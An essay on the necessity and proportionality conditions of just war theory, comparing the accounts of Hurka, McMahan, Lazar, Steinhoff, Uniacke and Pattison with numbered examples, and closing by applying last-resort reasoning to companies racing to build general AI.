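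McMahan's proposal is simpler. He argues that we assess proportionality by comparing the bad effects a war would cause with the good effects it would cause, especially the harms it would prevent others from causing, rather than by comparing two whole possible worlds. On this view, what the state would otherwise have done with its money is irrelevant. In the example of the two governments, the war scores 20 for both, and we do not have to decide which uses of a budget are permissible.

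### Why development aid is not an alternative

The Gulf War cost billions of dollars, and Hurka grants that the United States might have done more good by spending the money on development aid in Africa. He denies that this bears on whether the war was a last resort, because the benefits of aid are not among the war's just causes and would not result from achieving them. The war should be compared only with other ways of achieving its benefits, such as negotiating an Iraqi withdrawal. Without this restriction, hardly any war could be a last resort, because spending the same money on vaccines would usually save more lives.

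McMahan agrees that aid is irrelevant to necessity and to proportionality, but he thinks the opportunity to give aid instead may still make a war wrong. In *Proportionate Defense* he imagines a state that can afford either to stop a massacre abroad, saving 10,000 people, or to eradicate a disease, saving 100,000. The war could be both necessary and proportionate. Yet the state should arguably fight the disease, especially as the war would kill bystanders and soldiers while the medical programme would cost only money. McMahan concludes that just war theory needs a further principle for such cases, though he thinks it would be futile to write one into law. This seems a better answer to the aid objection than Hurka's, which explains why aid is no alternative to war but doesn't explain why a government may ignore it.

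Some cases are harder to classify, because the other policy would produce the same kind of benefit for different people. *Necessity and Other-Defence* describes a rescuer who can save one of two victims, each threatened by a different villain. She can save Victim A only by killing his villain, but she can save Victim B by breaking the other villain's finger. The paper holds that necessity does not determine whom she should save, because necessity compares means to one end, and saving A and saving B are different ends. It contrasts this with Kieran Oberman's view that we should describe the aim as broadly as possible. On that view, the rescuer's aim is to save a life, which she can do by breaking a finger, so killing is unnecessary.

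On Oberman's view, a government might be unable to justify a war to stop one massacre if it could stop another by threatening sanctions. *Necessity and Other-Defence* objects that this treats the victims as interchangeable. It would be odd to tell Victim A that killing the man at the lever is unnecessary because somebody else is easier to save. The rescuer may still have a strong reason to choose the gentler rescue, but McMahan's further principle could account for that without changing what necessity means.

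Necessity also depends on whose options count. Suppose one country can stop a threat by inflicting 10 or 5 units of harm, and another can stop it by inflicting 4 or 3. If necessity compares only each country's own options, the first may inflict 5. *Necessity and Other-Defence* defends a broader view on which necessity protects the target, so the only permissible harm is the 3 units that the second country would inflict. The first country may act only if it cannot know that the second will step in. On this view, an ally's diplomacy can make an invasion unnecessary even if the invader has no diplomatic options of its own.

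### Lazar's definition

*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* begins with the ordinary idea that harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker. Lazar then revises this definition several times to handle cases it gets wrong.

The ordinary idea overlooks bystanders. If a defender can stop his attacker equally well by shooting her in the arm or the leg, but the shot to the leg might also hit someone else, he must aim at the arm. The shot to the leg would be unnecessary even if the risk to the bystander were proportionate, as it might be if the defender were protecting nine other people as well as himself.

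The defender must also compare his options by morally weighted harm, as the case of the passer-by's broken finger showed. The weights must reflect the limits of liability, since Victoria may not kill Angela to prevent a slap. One way is to count harm at a reduced rate up to the amount for which the person is liable, and in full beyond it. Suppose that a death is 100 units of harm and Angela is liable to 5. If those 5 units count at a tenth of the usual weight, they add 0.5. The other 95 count in full, so killing her counts as 95.5 units.

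Lazar next proposes judging the options by the evidence available to the defender, a change he defends with the case of the hidden button. This brings in risk, so a gentler option may also be less likely to work.

Suppose that the defender has a 0.9 chance of saving his life if he kills his attacker, and a 0.5 chance if he disarms her, which would break one of her ribs. If necessity requires the least harmful option that could work, he must disarm her. He would have to do so even if it had only a 0.1 chance of success, so the requirement gives his own life little weight. Lazar tries setting a minimum chance of success, but any figure would be arbitrary. Lazar's next proposal lets the defender choose the option with the best chance of success, provided that the harm is proportionate and no gentler option has an equal or better chance. This has the same fault as McMahan and May's test, because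 the defender may kill his attacker even if disarming her has a 0.85 chance of success. If the proposal also allows gentler options with a "similar" chance, the same problem arises at the cutoff for similarity.

Lazar therefore drops the thresholds. On his final definition, a harm is necessary if, for each less harmful alternative, a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that the extra protection for the victims justifies the extra risk of morally weighted harm.

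He does not calculate an answer for the case of 0.5 and 0.9, but the earlier illustrative weights give one. Suppose a death counts as 100 units and a broken rib as 5, harm to the attacker counts at a tenth of its usual weight, and, for simplicity, the harm to her is certain. Killing her then inflicts 10 units and disarming her 0.5, a difference of 9.5. The extra 0.4 chance of survival is worth 40 units, so the defender may shoot. If shooting added only 0.05 to his chance of survival, the gain would be worth 5 units, and the defender would not be permitted to shoot.

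Lazar also asks about a defender who is sure to survive either way but would suffer a broken arm if he disarmed his attacker instead of killing her. If his broken arm counts as 10 units, he may kill her to avoid it under these weights, because killing her is only 9.5 units worse than disarming her. Most people would find that outrageous, which suggests that a tenth is too low a weight for harm to the attacker. At a fifth, killing her is 19 units worse than disarming her, so he may kill her for the extra 0.4 chance of survival but not for the extra 0.05 or to save his arm.

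McMahan reaches the same conclusion about acts of war. In one of his cases, soldiers can save 100 civilians for certain by a method that also kills two bystanders. Another method has a 99 per cent chance of saving the civilians and kills only ten liable enemy soldiers. He thinks the soldiers should use the second method, because the first saves only one more civilian on average, which cannot justify killing two innocent people. But if the certain method killed one bystander and the method that harmed nobody innocent had only an 80 per cent chance of success, they could use the certain method, because it would save 20 more civilians on average.

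### A limited war and a full war

Lazar writes each option as a pair, [harm inflicted, harm averted]. Both numbers are risks of morally weighted harm, so a unit of one counts as much as a unit of the other. He subtracts any harm the defender would suffer in carrying out the option from the second number. An option is proportionate if it inflicts no more harm than it averts. It is necessary if, compared with each less harmful option, the additional harm it inflicts is no greater than the additional harm it averts.

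*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* compares pairs of options, each written as [harm inflicted, harm averted]. A defender who could choose [10, 10] may not choose [11, 10], because the extra unit of harm achieves nothing, or [15, 14], because it inflicts 5 more units and averts only 4 more. These examples illustrate superfluous harm well, but they do not separate necessity from proportionality. By the rule that Lazar states later in the paper, [11, 10] and [15, 14] are disproportionate anyway, since each inflicts more harm than it averts.

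A war can be proportionate and still contain superfluous harm. Suppose an enemy has occupied a province. The government can do nothing, fight a limited war to recover the towns, or fight a full war to recover the whole province. The table gives two versions of the full war, which avert different amounts of harm.

| Option | Harm inflicted | Harm averted | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
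| Limited war | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Full war, averting 13 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Full war, averting 15.5 | 10 | 15.5 | 5.5 |

If the full war averts 13 units, both wars are proportionate. But the full war inflicts 6 more units than the limited war and averts only 4 more, so it is unnecessary by Lazar's test. It is also unnecessary by Hurka's test, because its balance of 3 is worse than the limited war's balance of 5.

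If the full war averts 15.5 units, the two tests give different results. The full war now averts 6.5 more units than the limited war and inflicts 6 more, so it passes Lazar's test. The limited war passes too, because Lazar compares each option only with less harmful ones, and the only less harmful option is doing nothing. Hurka's test compares each option with all the others and accepts only the one with the best balance, so it allows the full war and forbids the limited one.

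This is a strange result for a condition called last resort. Nobody would normally complain that a limited war was not a last resort because the government could have fought a bigger one. Hurka may have been thinking only of peaceful alternatives, but his general statement of necessity allows a choice only if its balance is better than that of any alternative. His test also implies that the government may do nothing, with a balance of 0, or fight the full war, with a balance of 5.5, but may not choose the option in between with a balance of 5. (If the full war averted exactly 15 units, the two wars would tie and neither would be better than every alternative. Changing "better than" to "at least as good as" would fix that.)

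McMahan's definition is close to Hurka's. He says necessity requires the morally best of the proportionate options, leaving aside the cost to those who act. That qualification matters in war because soldiers bear much of the cost of fighting on. In *Proportionate Defense* he also describes a case in which doing nothing is permissible but doing only part of the good one could do is wrong. Someone who need not help a stranger must, if she does help, prevent all the harm she can at no extra cost to herself. The full war does not fit this pattern, because it inflicts 6 more units of harm.

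Lazar's test is therefore the better account of a constraint on harm. It lets a defender accept a worse chance of saving himself because he is reluctant to hurt his attacker. The same permissiveness is a drawback when someone acts for others. In one of Lazar's examples, a defender can shoot his attacker or behead her with a samurai sword. Both would kill her, but the gun is more likely to work. If the only other option is to let her kill him, necessity permits either. A government that chose the sword when its citizens' lives were at stake would do the enemy no more harm than necessary, but it would fail badly to protect its citizens.

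### When necessity entails proportionality

Lazar's test also implies that a disproportionate harm is nearly always unnecessary. Suppose a defender can either do no harm (option A) or choose one of three harmful options, B, C and D. To check proportionality, he compares each harmful option with A. To check necessity, he compares all six possible pairs, including those three. If B inflicts more harm than it averts, it fails the comparison with A, so it cannot be necessary.

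This argument assumes that the defender can avoid doing harm. Lazar describes a case in which the defender cannot. An attacker is about to break the defender's wrist, and the defender is standing on a pressure pad. If he keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker. If he lifts it, a different dart will put her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot satisfies the necessity condition, because it averts the same harm as keeping it there and inflicts much less. But a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist. Proportionality compares what the defender does with doing no harm, even when he can't avoid harm, whereas necessity compares only the options he has.

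Lazar considers the view that the defender acts in justified self-defence because necessity is the only condition that matters. He prefers to say that lifting the foot is the lesser of two wrongs. The defender ought to do it, but nobody could justify that much harm as a defence against a broken wrist.

He then adds a third option. By pressing harder, the defender can release a dart that gives the attacker a bad headache and will probably stop her. Suppose the hospital option inflicts 30 units of harm and averts 10, while the headache inflicts 2 and averts 8. Putting her in hospital inflicts 28 more units and averts only 2 more, so it is now unnecessary. More generally, if one option inflicts more harm than it averts and a gentler option does not, the extra harm the first inflicts must exceed the extra harm it averts.

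Lazar concludes that necessity entails proportionality whenever the defender has at least one proportionate option, but his definition does not quite support this. Suppose there are only two options. The first inflicts 5 units of harm and averts 4, and the second inflicts 10 and averts 12. Only the second is proportionate, yet the first still counts as necessary because no option is less harmful. For the entailment to hold, the proportionate option must also be less harmful than the disproportionate one. Doing nothing always meets that requirement, and a government deciding whether to start a war can nearly always do nothing, so the exception is unlikely to matter much in practice.

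Necessity and proportionality also differ in how they apply to groups. Lazar imagines three people, each facing a different killer. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing his own attacker, but together they could overpower all three without killing anyone. If each reasonably expects no help, each killing is both necessary and proportionate. As a group, they have killed three people unnecessarily, though still not disproportionately. Lazar holds that a campaign is proportionate if every act in it is, but that the same is not true of necessity. McMahan reports an argument by Patrick Tomlin that proportionate acts can also form a disproportionate campaign, when an army does more harm than it needs to win. For example, either of two raids might be enough to win, inflicting 6 units of harm and averting 10. If each crew reasonably believes that the other has turned back, each raid is proportionate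 on its crew's evidence, but together they inflict 12 units to avert 10.

Soldiers who fight for an unjust cause raise a different problem. By Hurka's rules their acts have no relevant benefits, so the second number in each of their pairs is 0, and none of their attacks can be proportionate or necessary. Yet if they could take a village by inflicting either 4 or 10 units of harm, it would plainly be worse to inflict 10. McMahan accepts a simple form of necessity here, on which soldiers who are going to do wrong in any case must still choose the less harmful way. As in the pressure pad case, one can compare harmful options even when none of them is justified.

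### When war is the only means

Suppose now that war is the only way to achieve the just cause, and that it would inflict 20 units of harm and avert 15. Hurka holds that a war can be a last resort and still be disproportionate, because the only way to achieve certain goods may do too much harm. One of his examples is a possible NATO war over the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO had a just cause but faced the same risk of nuclear war as over Hungary in 1956.

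His own formula makes this difficult to say. The war has a balance of minus 5, which is worse than the balance of 0 for doing nothing. If doing nothing counts as an alternative, the war is not a last resort, and Hurka's claim is false of it. Lazar would accept that result. He notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* that if the alternative to war is submission, last resort and proportionality become the same question.

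Hurka can exclude doing nothing from the comparison because it is not a way of achieving the just cause. This is consistent with what he says about development aid, and it leaves no alternative to compare with the war, which is therefore a last resort by default. But a government can nearly always do something peaceful that has some chance, however small, of achieving its just cause. Suppose that a diplomatic note would do no harm and would avert 0.01 units of harm on average. The note is a way of pursuing the just cause, and its balance of 0.01 is better than the war's minus 5, so the war is not a last resort. Hurka's comparison was meant to answer Walzer's point that one can always send another note, but here that point defeats Hurka's claim that the two conditions are independent.

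The claim holds for one kind of war even if doing nothing counts as an alternative. If "sufficiently positive" means a balance of at least 3, say, a war at [20, 22] is better than doing nothing but still disproportionate. However, if the weights already reflect how much worse it is to kill people than to fail to save them, it is unclear why a government should need an additional margin. In any case, a war at [20, 15] is not of this kind, because its balance is well below zero.

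McMahan explicitly treats the two conditions as independent, giving each a different comparison. Proportionality compares an act of defence with submission or, if the victims are other people, with not intervening. Necessity compares it with other ways of avoiding the same harm, including negotiation and retreat. On this view the war at [20, 15] is necessary but disproportionate. The diplomatic note does not change that if an alternative counts only when it has a similar chance of success. But McMahan also thinks that a large enough reduction in harm to innocent people can make up for a lower chance of success. If this is true however low the chance, the note can still make the war unnecessary.

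His 2016 chapter makes it harder still to describe the war as necessary. There he says that the necessary option is the best of the proportionate ones, which rules out a disproportionate war. Proportionality is therefore a filter applied first, which is also how Lazar describes its role. It then seems more natural to say that the question of necessity does not arise for such a war than to say that the war meets the condition.

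The verdict on the war is the same on all these accounts, but the reason for it affects what the government should do next. If a war is wrong because a less harmful means would work, the government should use that means and can still achieve its just cause. If a war is wrong because even the only effective means would do too much harm, the government may have to let the aggressor keep what it took, as NATO did in 1968. McMahan thinks violating proportionality may be worse than violating necessity, because a victim whose only effective defence is disproportionate has no permissible way to avoid the harm. Lazar also thinks the difference matters, because a proportionate but unnecessary defence is at least better than doing nothing, while one that is also disproportionate is worse.

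## Should the tests be merged into one?

Hurka and Lazar treat necessity as a kind of weighing, as proportionality is, but they keep the two as separate conditions. In *The Ethics of War and the Force of Law* (2021), Uwe Steinhoff merges them. He requires a government only to have a just cause, to fight a proportionate war, and to know that it meets both requirements. In his view, "last resort" is a label for considerations about the alternatives to war, which a government must already weigh when it judges proportionality. He also writes that a means that is not reliable enough is "thus disproportionate".

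Steinhoff, in *Just Cause and the Continuous Application of Jus ad Bellum*, explains that whether a war is proportionate depends partly on what other means are available and how likely they are to bring the same benefits. Suppose a war to free a province would kill 10,000 people and save 60,000. If an embargo would save almost as many and kill hardly anyone, the war's 10,000 deaths would achieve very little more than the embargo would, so they would be excessive.

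Steinhoff merges just cause into the same judgement. Many people think that someone may kill an attacker to save her own arm. If she could save it just as safely by knocking him down, most theorists would say that she has a just cause for killing him but that killing him is unnecessary. Steinhoff says that she has a just cause only for knocking him down. He compares this with the view of the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought that Britain was justified in waging a war against the Nazis, but not the war it actually waged.

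There are precedents for treating last resort and proportionality as part of just cause. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that a ruler has a just cause for retaking what belongs to him if he can get it only by war. Suárez accepted only causes serious enough to match the losses a war would bring.

### The car window

Uniacke (2023) replies in *In Defence of Necessity* that merging the tests hides a difference between two kinds of judgement. To judge necessity, a government has to settle whether it needs to use force at all, and then how much. If its ambassador could recover the province, it doesn't need force. If it needs to retake three border towns but also flattens the enemy's capital, it uses more force than it needs. These judgements are mainly predictions, and nobody can make them without first saying what the force is for. To judge proportionality, the government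 has to compare values and decide whether what the force would achieve matters enough to justify the harm.

Uniacke's main example is a locked car with children inside who have heat exhaustion. A rescuer could smash the window with somebody's valuable antique war club or try a screwdriver, which is much less likely to break toughened glass in time. According to Uniacke, choosing between them means comparing two tools for the same job, as a cook does when picking an electric mixer over a hand whisk. To judge proportionality, the rescuer compares the damage to the club and the car with the plight of the children. Uniacke therefore thinks Steinhoff is confused when he calls an unreliable means disproportionate. An unreliable means may fail to do what the rescuer needs, but it is disproportionate only if it does more harm than its result is worth.

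Now suppose that the rescuer also has a house brick, which would break the glass at least as well as the club. Using the club would still be proportionate, because the children matter far more than an antique, but it would be wrong because the damage to the club is unnecessary. Steinhoff might answer that damaging the club is disproportionate in relation to damaging the brick. Uniacke objects that this changes what is being compared. Proportionality in the ordinary sense compares the damage with the good it achieves, so it would be disproportionate to smash the window with either tool to rescue some wilting flowers.

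She is right that these are different comparisons. But Steinhoff's imagined answer is not confused, because Lazar's test works the same way. The club does more damage than the brick and achieves nothing extra, so no additional good justifies the additional harm. The rescuer is still weighing harm against good, but for a second time, after comparing the damage with the children's lives.

The screwdriver is a harder case for Uniacke. Suppose that there is one child in the car and time for only one attempt, and that the screwdriver has a 90 per cent chance of working and the club a 99 per cent chance. Hardly anyone would hesitate to use the club. Now suppose that the rescuer has a van instead of a club. Ramming the car would have the same 99 per cent chance of freeing the child, but it would break both legs of a man trapped beside it. With the illustrative weights used earlier, a death counts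 as 100 units and each broken leg as 10, so the extra 9 percentage points are worth 9 units. That is more than the club is worth but less than the 20 units of harm to the man, so the rescuer should use the club in the first case and the screwdriver in the second.

The screwdriver is equally reliable in both cases. Whether it is reliable enough depends on how much harm the better tool would do, and predictions about glass can't settle that. Uniacke accepts that judgements of necessity can involve evaluating risks and costs, but she thinks they are primarily predictions. That is fair for some of her other examples, such as whether someone can avoid a blow by ducking, but much less convincing for war. When a government has to decide how much chance of freeing a province to give up to spare 5,000 lives, the hardest part is weighing one against the other, and it would still have to do that with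 perfect forecasts.

### The cabin boy

"Necessity" is also the name of a legal defence for people who break the law in an emergency to avoid something worse, for example by driving a badly injured person to hospital on an expired licence. Steinhoff calls this a "balance of interests" defence and thinks it supports his merger. Uniacke points out that the driver would lose the defence if a competent licensed driver had been available, however urgently the patient needed a doctor. Likewise, someone may not divert a runaway trolley onto one person if she could stop it with an emergency brake.

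Uniacke finds the clearest separation of necessity and proportionality in the English case of Dudley and Stephens (1884). Two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate an unconscious cabin boy so that they and a third man might survive. The jury accepted that they would not otherwise have lived until their rescue, and that the boy would have died well before them. The court still refused to accept that the killing was the lesser evil. On her reading, the sailors met the necessity condition but not the proportionality condition.

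The jury's findings were less favourable to the sailors than this suggests. The jurors said only what would probably have happened, and they found no greater necessity for killing the boy than for killing one of the men. If the boy was about to die anyway, the sailors might have waited for his death and killed nobody. The judges also asked who would judge such a necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives, and they feared that criminals would use the defence as an excuse.

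The case shows that one can answer the two questions separately, but not that a merged test would acquit the sailors. They killed one innocent person to save three, fewer than the five saved in the trolley case, and they used his death as a means.

### Why war might differ from self-defence

In *Reply to Critics*, Steinhoff (2023) responds to Uniacke's objection, among others. He treats necessity and proportionality as separate conditions for justifying self-defence, but holds that just war theorists must merge them.

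Steinhoff's definition of necessity makes it easy to see why necessity and proportionality are separate conditions in self-defence. Lang (2023) reports in *Getting on to the Same Page* that Steinhoff requires a defender to choose the mildest of the means that are equally effective and safe. She can do this without weighing anything, by setting aside every option that is less safe for her and picking the gentlest of the rest. This may seem too hard on the attacker, but she still has to ask separately whether the harm is proportionate.

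This definition does not work well for war, because wars kill people who have not attacked anyone. As McMahan's case of the two bystanders showed, soldiers should sometimes choose a slightly less reliable method that spares innocent people. A necessity condition for war therefore has to allow some loss of effectiveness in return for less harm, and a general must weigh one against the other.

This seems the best reason for treating war differently, and it fits Steinhoff's general emphasis on lesser-evil justifications. It shows that judging necessity in war involves the same kind of weighing as judging proportionality, roughly as Hurka argues in *Proportionality and Necessity*. But a government may still need to do this weighing more than once.

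### What a single test has to compare

Suppose that war A would inflict 10 units of harm and avert 15, while a negotiated settlement would inflict 1 and avert 14. War B would inflict 20 units and avert 15, and there is no other way of achieving its just cause. War A is wrong because the settlement would avert almost as much harm while inflicting far less, and war B is wrong because it would inflict more harm than it averts. A merged test can condemn both wars, but only if it compares a war with its alternatives and also compares the harm the war inflicts with the harm it averts.

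| Test | War A | War B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conditions | Forbidden as unnecessary | Forbidden as disproportionate |
| One test, comparing war only with doing nothing | Permitted | Forbidden |
| One test, comparing war only with other ways of achieving the cause | Forbidden | Permitted by default |
| One test, comparing war with both | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The political theorist James Pattison, who took part in the same symposium on Steinhoff's book as Uniacke, describes a test of the last kind. Like McMahan, he compares a war with not fighting to judge proportionality, and with other options to judge necessity, but he thinks a single principle could include both comparisons. This principle must permit the same wars as the separate conditions, because a war satisfies it only by satisfying both. To that extent, the dispute is about explanation and presentation.

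Calling the single principle proportionality is odd, though. Lazar showed that a necessary harm is nearly always proportionate if doing nothing is one of the options, but a proportionate harm is often unnecessary. War A fails his necessity test because the settlement is better, and war B fails it because doing nothing is better. If one of the two conditions is redundant, it is proportionality, the reverse of what Steinhoff claims.

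Steinhoff's own version could give different verdicts, because he denies that last resort is a necessary condition for a justified war. He thinks governments must consider alternatives, but that a better one might not always be decisive. He allows that two sides could justifiably fight a war by agreement. Suppose two states send volunteers to settle a border dispute by battle, although arbitrators could have settled it. A separate condition of last resort seems to forbid the battle. A test that gives hardly any weight to harms the fighters have accepted might permit it, much as we permit boxing. But real wars harm many people who never agreed to fight, so this difference has little practical importance.

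### Pattison's two levels

Pattison thinks that Steinhoff merges too few of the conditions. He argues that every condition for going to war, including just cause and right intention, reduces to proportionality in what he calls the ideal morality of war, which largely leaves aside the risk of abuse and the difficulty of finding out the facts. His version of proportionality involves more than counting lives, because it gives more weight to harm that a government does than to harm that it allows, and takes account of whether the harm is intended.

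On this view the other conditions are only signs that a war is likely to be proportionate. Pattison says that if large armies tended to protect people better, we could add a "principle of large armies" to the list, but nobody would think an army's size mattered in itself. He gives the example of a state that goes to war to annex a remote, uninhabited island. To placate the other country's civilians, it gives them so much money, technology and medicine that deaths there fall dramatically. The war does far more good than harm, so Pattison counts it as proportionate, although it has no just cause.

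The example suggests that proportionality is not enough even in ideal theory. The state could hand over the medicine without seizing the island, and the war is clearly worse than that option. If we leave it out because giving away medicine is not another way of getting the island, we credit the annexation with benefits that did not require it. Hurka's rules avoid the problem by excluding benefits that do not come from achieving a just cause.

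A government has to know what a war is for before it can tell which benefits count, and why negotiation is a relevant alternative but development aid is not. Uniacke similarly says that a condition of necessity raises the question "necessary to/for what?" Just cause supplies the answer, so it does more than indicate that a war will probably be proportionate.

Pattison nevertheless wants to keep the standard conditions in practice. He imagines advising the president of South Africa on whether to join an intervention to protect the Tigrayan people in Ethiopia. Telling the president only that the war should be proportionate would not help much. The separate conditions break the question into parts that advisers can investigate. They also work as filters. A war that responds neither to serious aggression nor to mass violations of basic rights is very unlikely to be proportionate, so the president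 can probably reject it without calculating further. Last resort reminds leaders to pursue other options and lets critics make a specific complaint, for example that the American and British governments should have given Hans Blix more time in 2003. Pattison regards these conditions as guidelines that allow exceptions.

### Which version is easier to abuse?

Pattison's practical argument is that a single test makes it too easy for a government to claim only that its war is proportionate. A minister who announces that a war will save 20,000 lives on balance has not said whether talks would save 19,000 without any fighting. Under a separate condition of last resort, she also has to make a claim about such alternatives, and journalists and opponents can challenge it. She may lie about that too, but she has to be more specific.

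Steinhoff thinks it is dangerous to keep the conditions separate. He doubts that all politicians, soldiers and citizens could grasp that a country may have a just cause for war and still be wrong to fight. Someone who hears that the cause is just may take that as permission to fight. He thinks it safer to say that there is no just cause for a war that would be disproportionate.

The debate over Iraq counts somewhat against him, since many commentators accepted the cause but opposed the war because peaceful options remained. However, they had months to argue about it, and the public does not always have that long. His worry also applies better to just cause than to last resort. People may be more willing to fight if they are told their cause is just, but the requirement of last resort at least reminds them to look for alternatives.

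Another drawback of a long list is double counting. If a war has only a small chance of success, critics can say that it offers no reasonable hope of success, that its expected benefits are too small for its harms, and that peaceful means would do better. These three objections may all rest on the same estimate of the army's chances. Steinhoff complains of similar duplication in theories that treat just cause as a particularly weighty aim. Their supporters judge proportionality in general terms when they list the just causes, and again when they assess the war, and only the second judgement is decisive. Pattison answers that the first step is a quick way to rule out bad wars. That seems a good enough reason to keep it, as long as nobody treats the number of failed conditions as a measure of how bad a war is.

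According to Pattison, Steinhoff told him at a workshop that he aimed to advise philosophers. Yet the book opens with a promise of practical guidance, and *Reply to Critics* responds to the charges that his list is too short for practical purposes and that it is too long for ideal theory.

Steinhoff's own theory also makes it awkward for him to leave the practical question to others. He denies that there is a deep morality of war independent of human practice, and holds that widely accepted laws and conventions partly determine what is right. Lang retells Steinhoff's example of a village where something in the water makes everyone prone to psychotic but non-lethal attacks. One villager at first defends himself as gently as he can. When he learns that the others use more force than they need, he adopts their looser standard, and Steinhoff thinks this is permissible. Lang objects that the extra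 force may still be wrong, even if the others have lost their standing to complain.

If conventions have this power, it matters that the International Court of Justice requires states to meet separate conditions of necessity and proportionality. Steinhoff could answer that conventions settle how much force states may use but leave philosophers free to classify the reasons as they like. Proportionality in law is also so close in meaning to necessity that the court's two conditions may not match the two that philosophers distinguish. Still, someone who thinks accepted rules help determine what is moral has more reason than Pattison to care how those rules are worded.

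### Relaxing one condition and keeping the other

Keeping the conditions separate affects the verdict if someone wants to relax only one of them. Uniacke notes that one could reject proportionality as a condition of defensive force while still forbidding more force than the defence needs, though she thinks this would be a mistake. German criminal law comes close to this position. It generally lets a person under attack use whatever force she needs to stop the attack, and the courts restrict her mainly where the harm would be grossly disproportionate.

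*The Limited Reach of Ad Bellum Proportionality* (2025) defends an exemption of this kind for states. It argues that establishing before a war whether it will be disproportionate seems impossible, and that all states would benefit from agreeing that they need not ensure their defensive wars are proportionate. The idea has some appeal. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nobody could have said how many people would die if the Ukrainians resisted, and it seems harsh to make their right to resist depend on that number.

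A state could be exempt from proportionality and still have a duty to look for alternatives. Suppose a defensive war would inflict 14 units of harm and avert 10, and the invader sincerely offers a treaty that would avert 9 and inflict none. The exemption removes the objection that the war inflicts more harm than it averts. Necessity still forbids the war, because the war would inflict 14 more units of harm than the treaty and avert only 1 more. If the tests were merged, the exemption would also remove the duty to consider the treaty.

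The same distinction matters for McMahan, who argues that Israel's war in Gaza violated both necessity and proportionality. If defensive wars were exempt from proportionality, and this war counted as defensive, he could no longer condemn it simply for killing too many innocent people relative to the lives it saved. He could still argue that the war was unnecessary because Israel should have strengthened its barrier and stationed more troops behind it instead.

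## Have alternatives to racing toward general AI been tried?

General AI means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and racing toward it means building it as fast as possible to stay ahead of rivals. Some people defend racing with an argument that resembles a government's case for war. They concede that the technology is dangerous but say that holding back would be worse, because a rival would then build it first.

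### Racing as a necessity claim

The argument for racing can be put in terms of the necessity condition. General AI may cause a catastrophe, because its makers could lose control of it or because someone could use it to build weapons or entrench a dictatorship. But if a careful developer holds back, less careful or more malicious rivals will build it anyway. On this argument, the careful developer lowers the total danger by racing, and is permitted to impose the danger that remains because no less harmful option would work well enough.

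Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a prominent version of this argument. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

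Only the reason about authoritarian states is a necessity claim. The benefits bear on proportionality, and anyone confident that AI can be safe has less danger to justify. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would not, rivals are not his only reason for continuing.

Amodei denies that he wants to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He also admits that while leading gives a company more influence over the others, it speeds up the whole field. This weakens the necessity claim, because speeding up rivals adds to the danger the developer wants to avert.

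The claim also assumes that someone will build general AI whatever this developer does. The American writer Dave Karpf disputes this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because technologies develop where the money is, and regulation changes what is profitable.

The case for racing also depends on who the rival is. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company cannot use the danger of a dictatorship getting general AI first to explain why it must stay ahead of another American company. It would need a different argument, such as that its American competitors are reckless.

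### Where the comparison with war is weak

Applying last resort to AI is an inference from the ethics of war. The philosophers discussed so far developed their tests for armies and people under attack, and an AI developer differs from both.

The people a developer puts at risk are not liable to be harmed. A government may give less weight to the deaths of an aggressor's soldiers, but a catastrophe with general AI could kill people everywhere, including children in countries with no AI industry, and their deaths count in full. A developer therefore needs a larger reduction in danger to justify the risk it creates than a government would need to justify the same expected number of deaths among enemy soldiers.

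On the other hand, a developer does not aim to harm anyone, whereas soldiers kill enemy soldiers on purpose. People who think intended harm is worse than harm done as a side effect will therefore judge racing less severely. It matters less that the harm is only a risk, because Lazar's definition of necessity already compares risks. A 5 per cent chance of killing everyone alive means about 400 million expected deaths.

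Racing might also make the people at risk safer. If a reckless rival is certain to build general AI, everyone is already in danger, as were the Rwandans whom an intervention might have accidentally killed. A developer that reduced this danger by racing would have a good answer to people who objected to the risks of racing. But it would have to show that racing reduces the danger, and it is not an impartial judge of that.

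A rival that trains a model has not attacked the developer racing against it and may never misuse the model. In this respect racing resembles preventive war, which a government fights to stop a threat that has not yet formed, and which most just war theorists reject. Unlike preventive war, racing does no violence to the rival. But each developer that races is part of the threat that the others cite as their reason for racing.

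Delay leads to deaths, as it did in the examples of talks and sanctions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose that slowing down for a year would delay these cures by a year, and that 5 million people would die as a result. About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The slowdown would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut that chance by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

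This favours a year's delay if the danger is anywhere near as large as many AI developers say. But it assumes that developers would use the year to make AI safer and that no rival would use it to take the lead.

### Pledges and pauses by single companies

From 2023 Anthropic had a policy of pausing development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped this pledge less than two and a half years later, in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to news reports, the new version said the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge was much the same as the one AI developers give for racing.

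Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, describes a second pledge by Anthropic, from June 2026, to slow down only if every rival did too. The blogger says Anthropic will never have to keep it, because one of the rivals will never slow down. This is a little unfair, since a conditional pledge can be a real offer, provided the company names terms its rivals could meet and a way to check whether they have met them.

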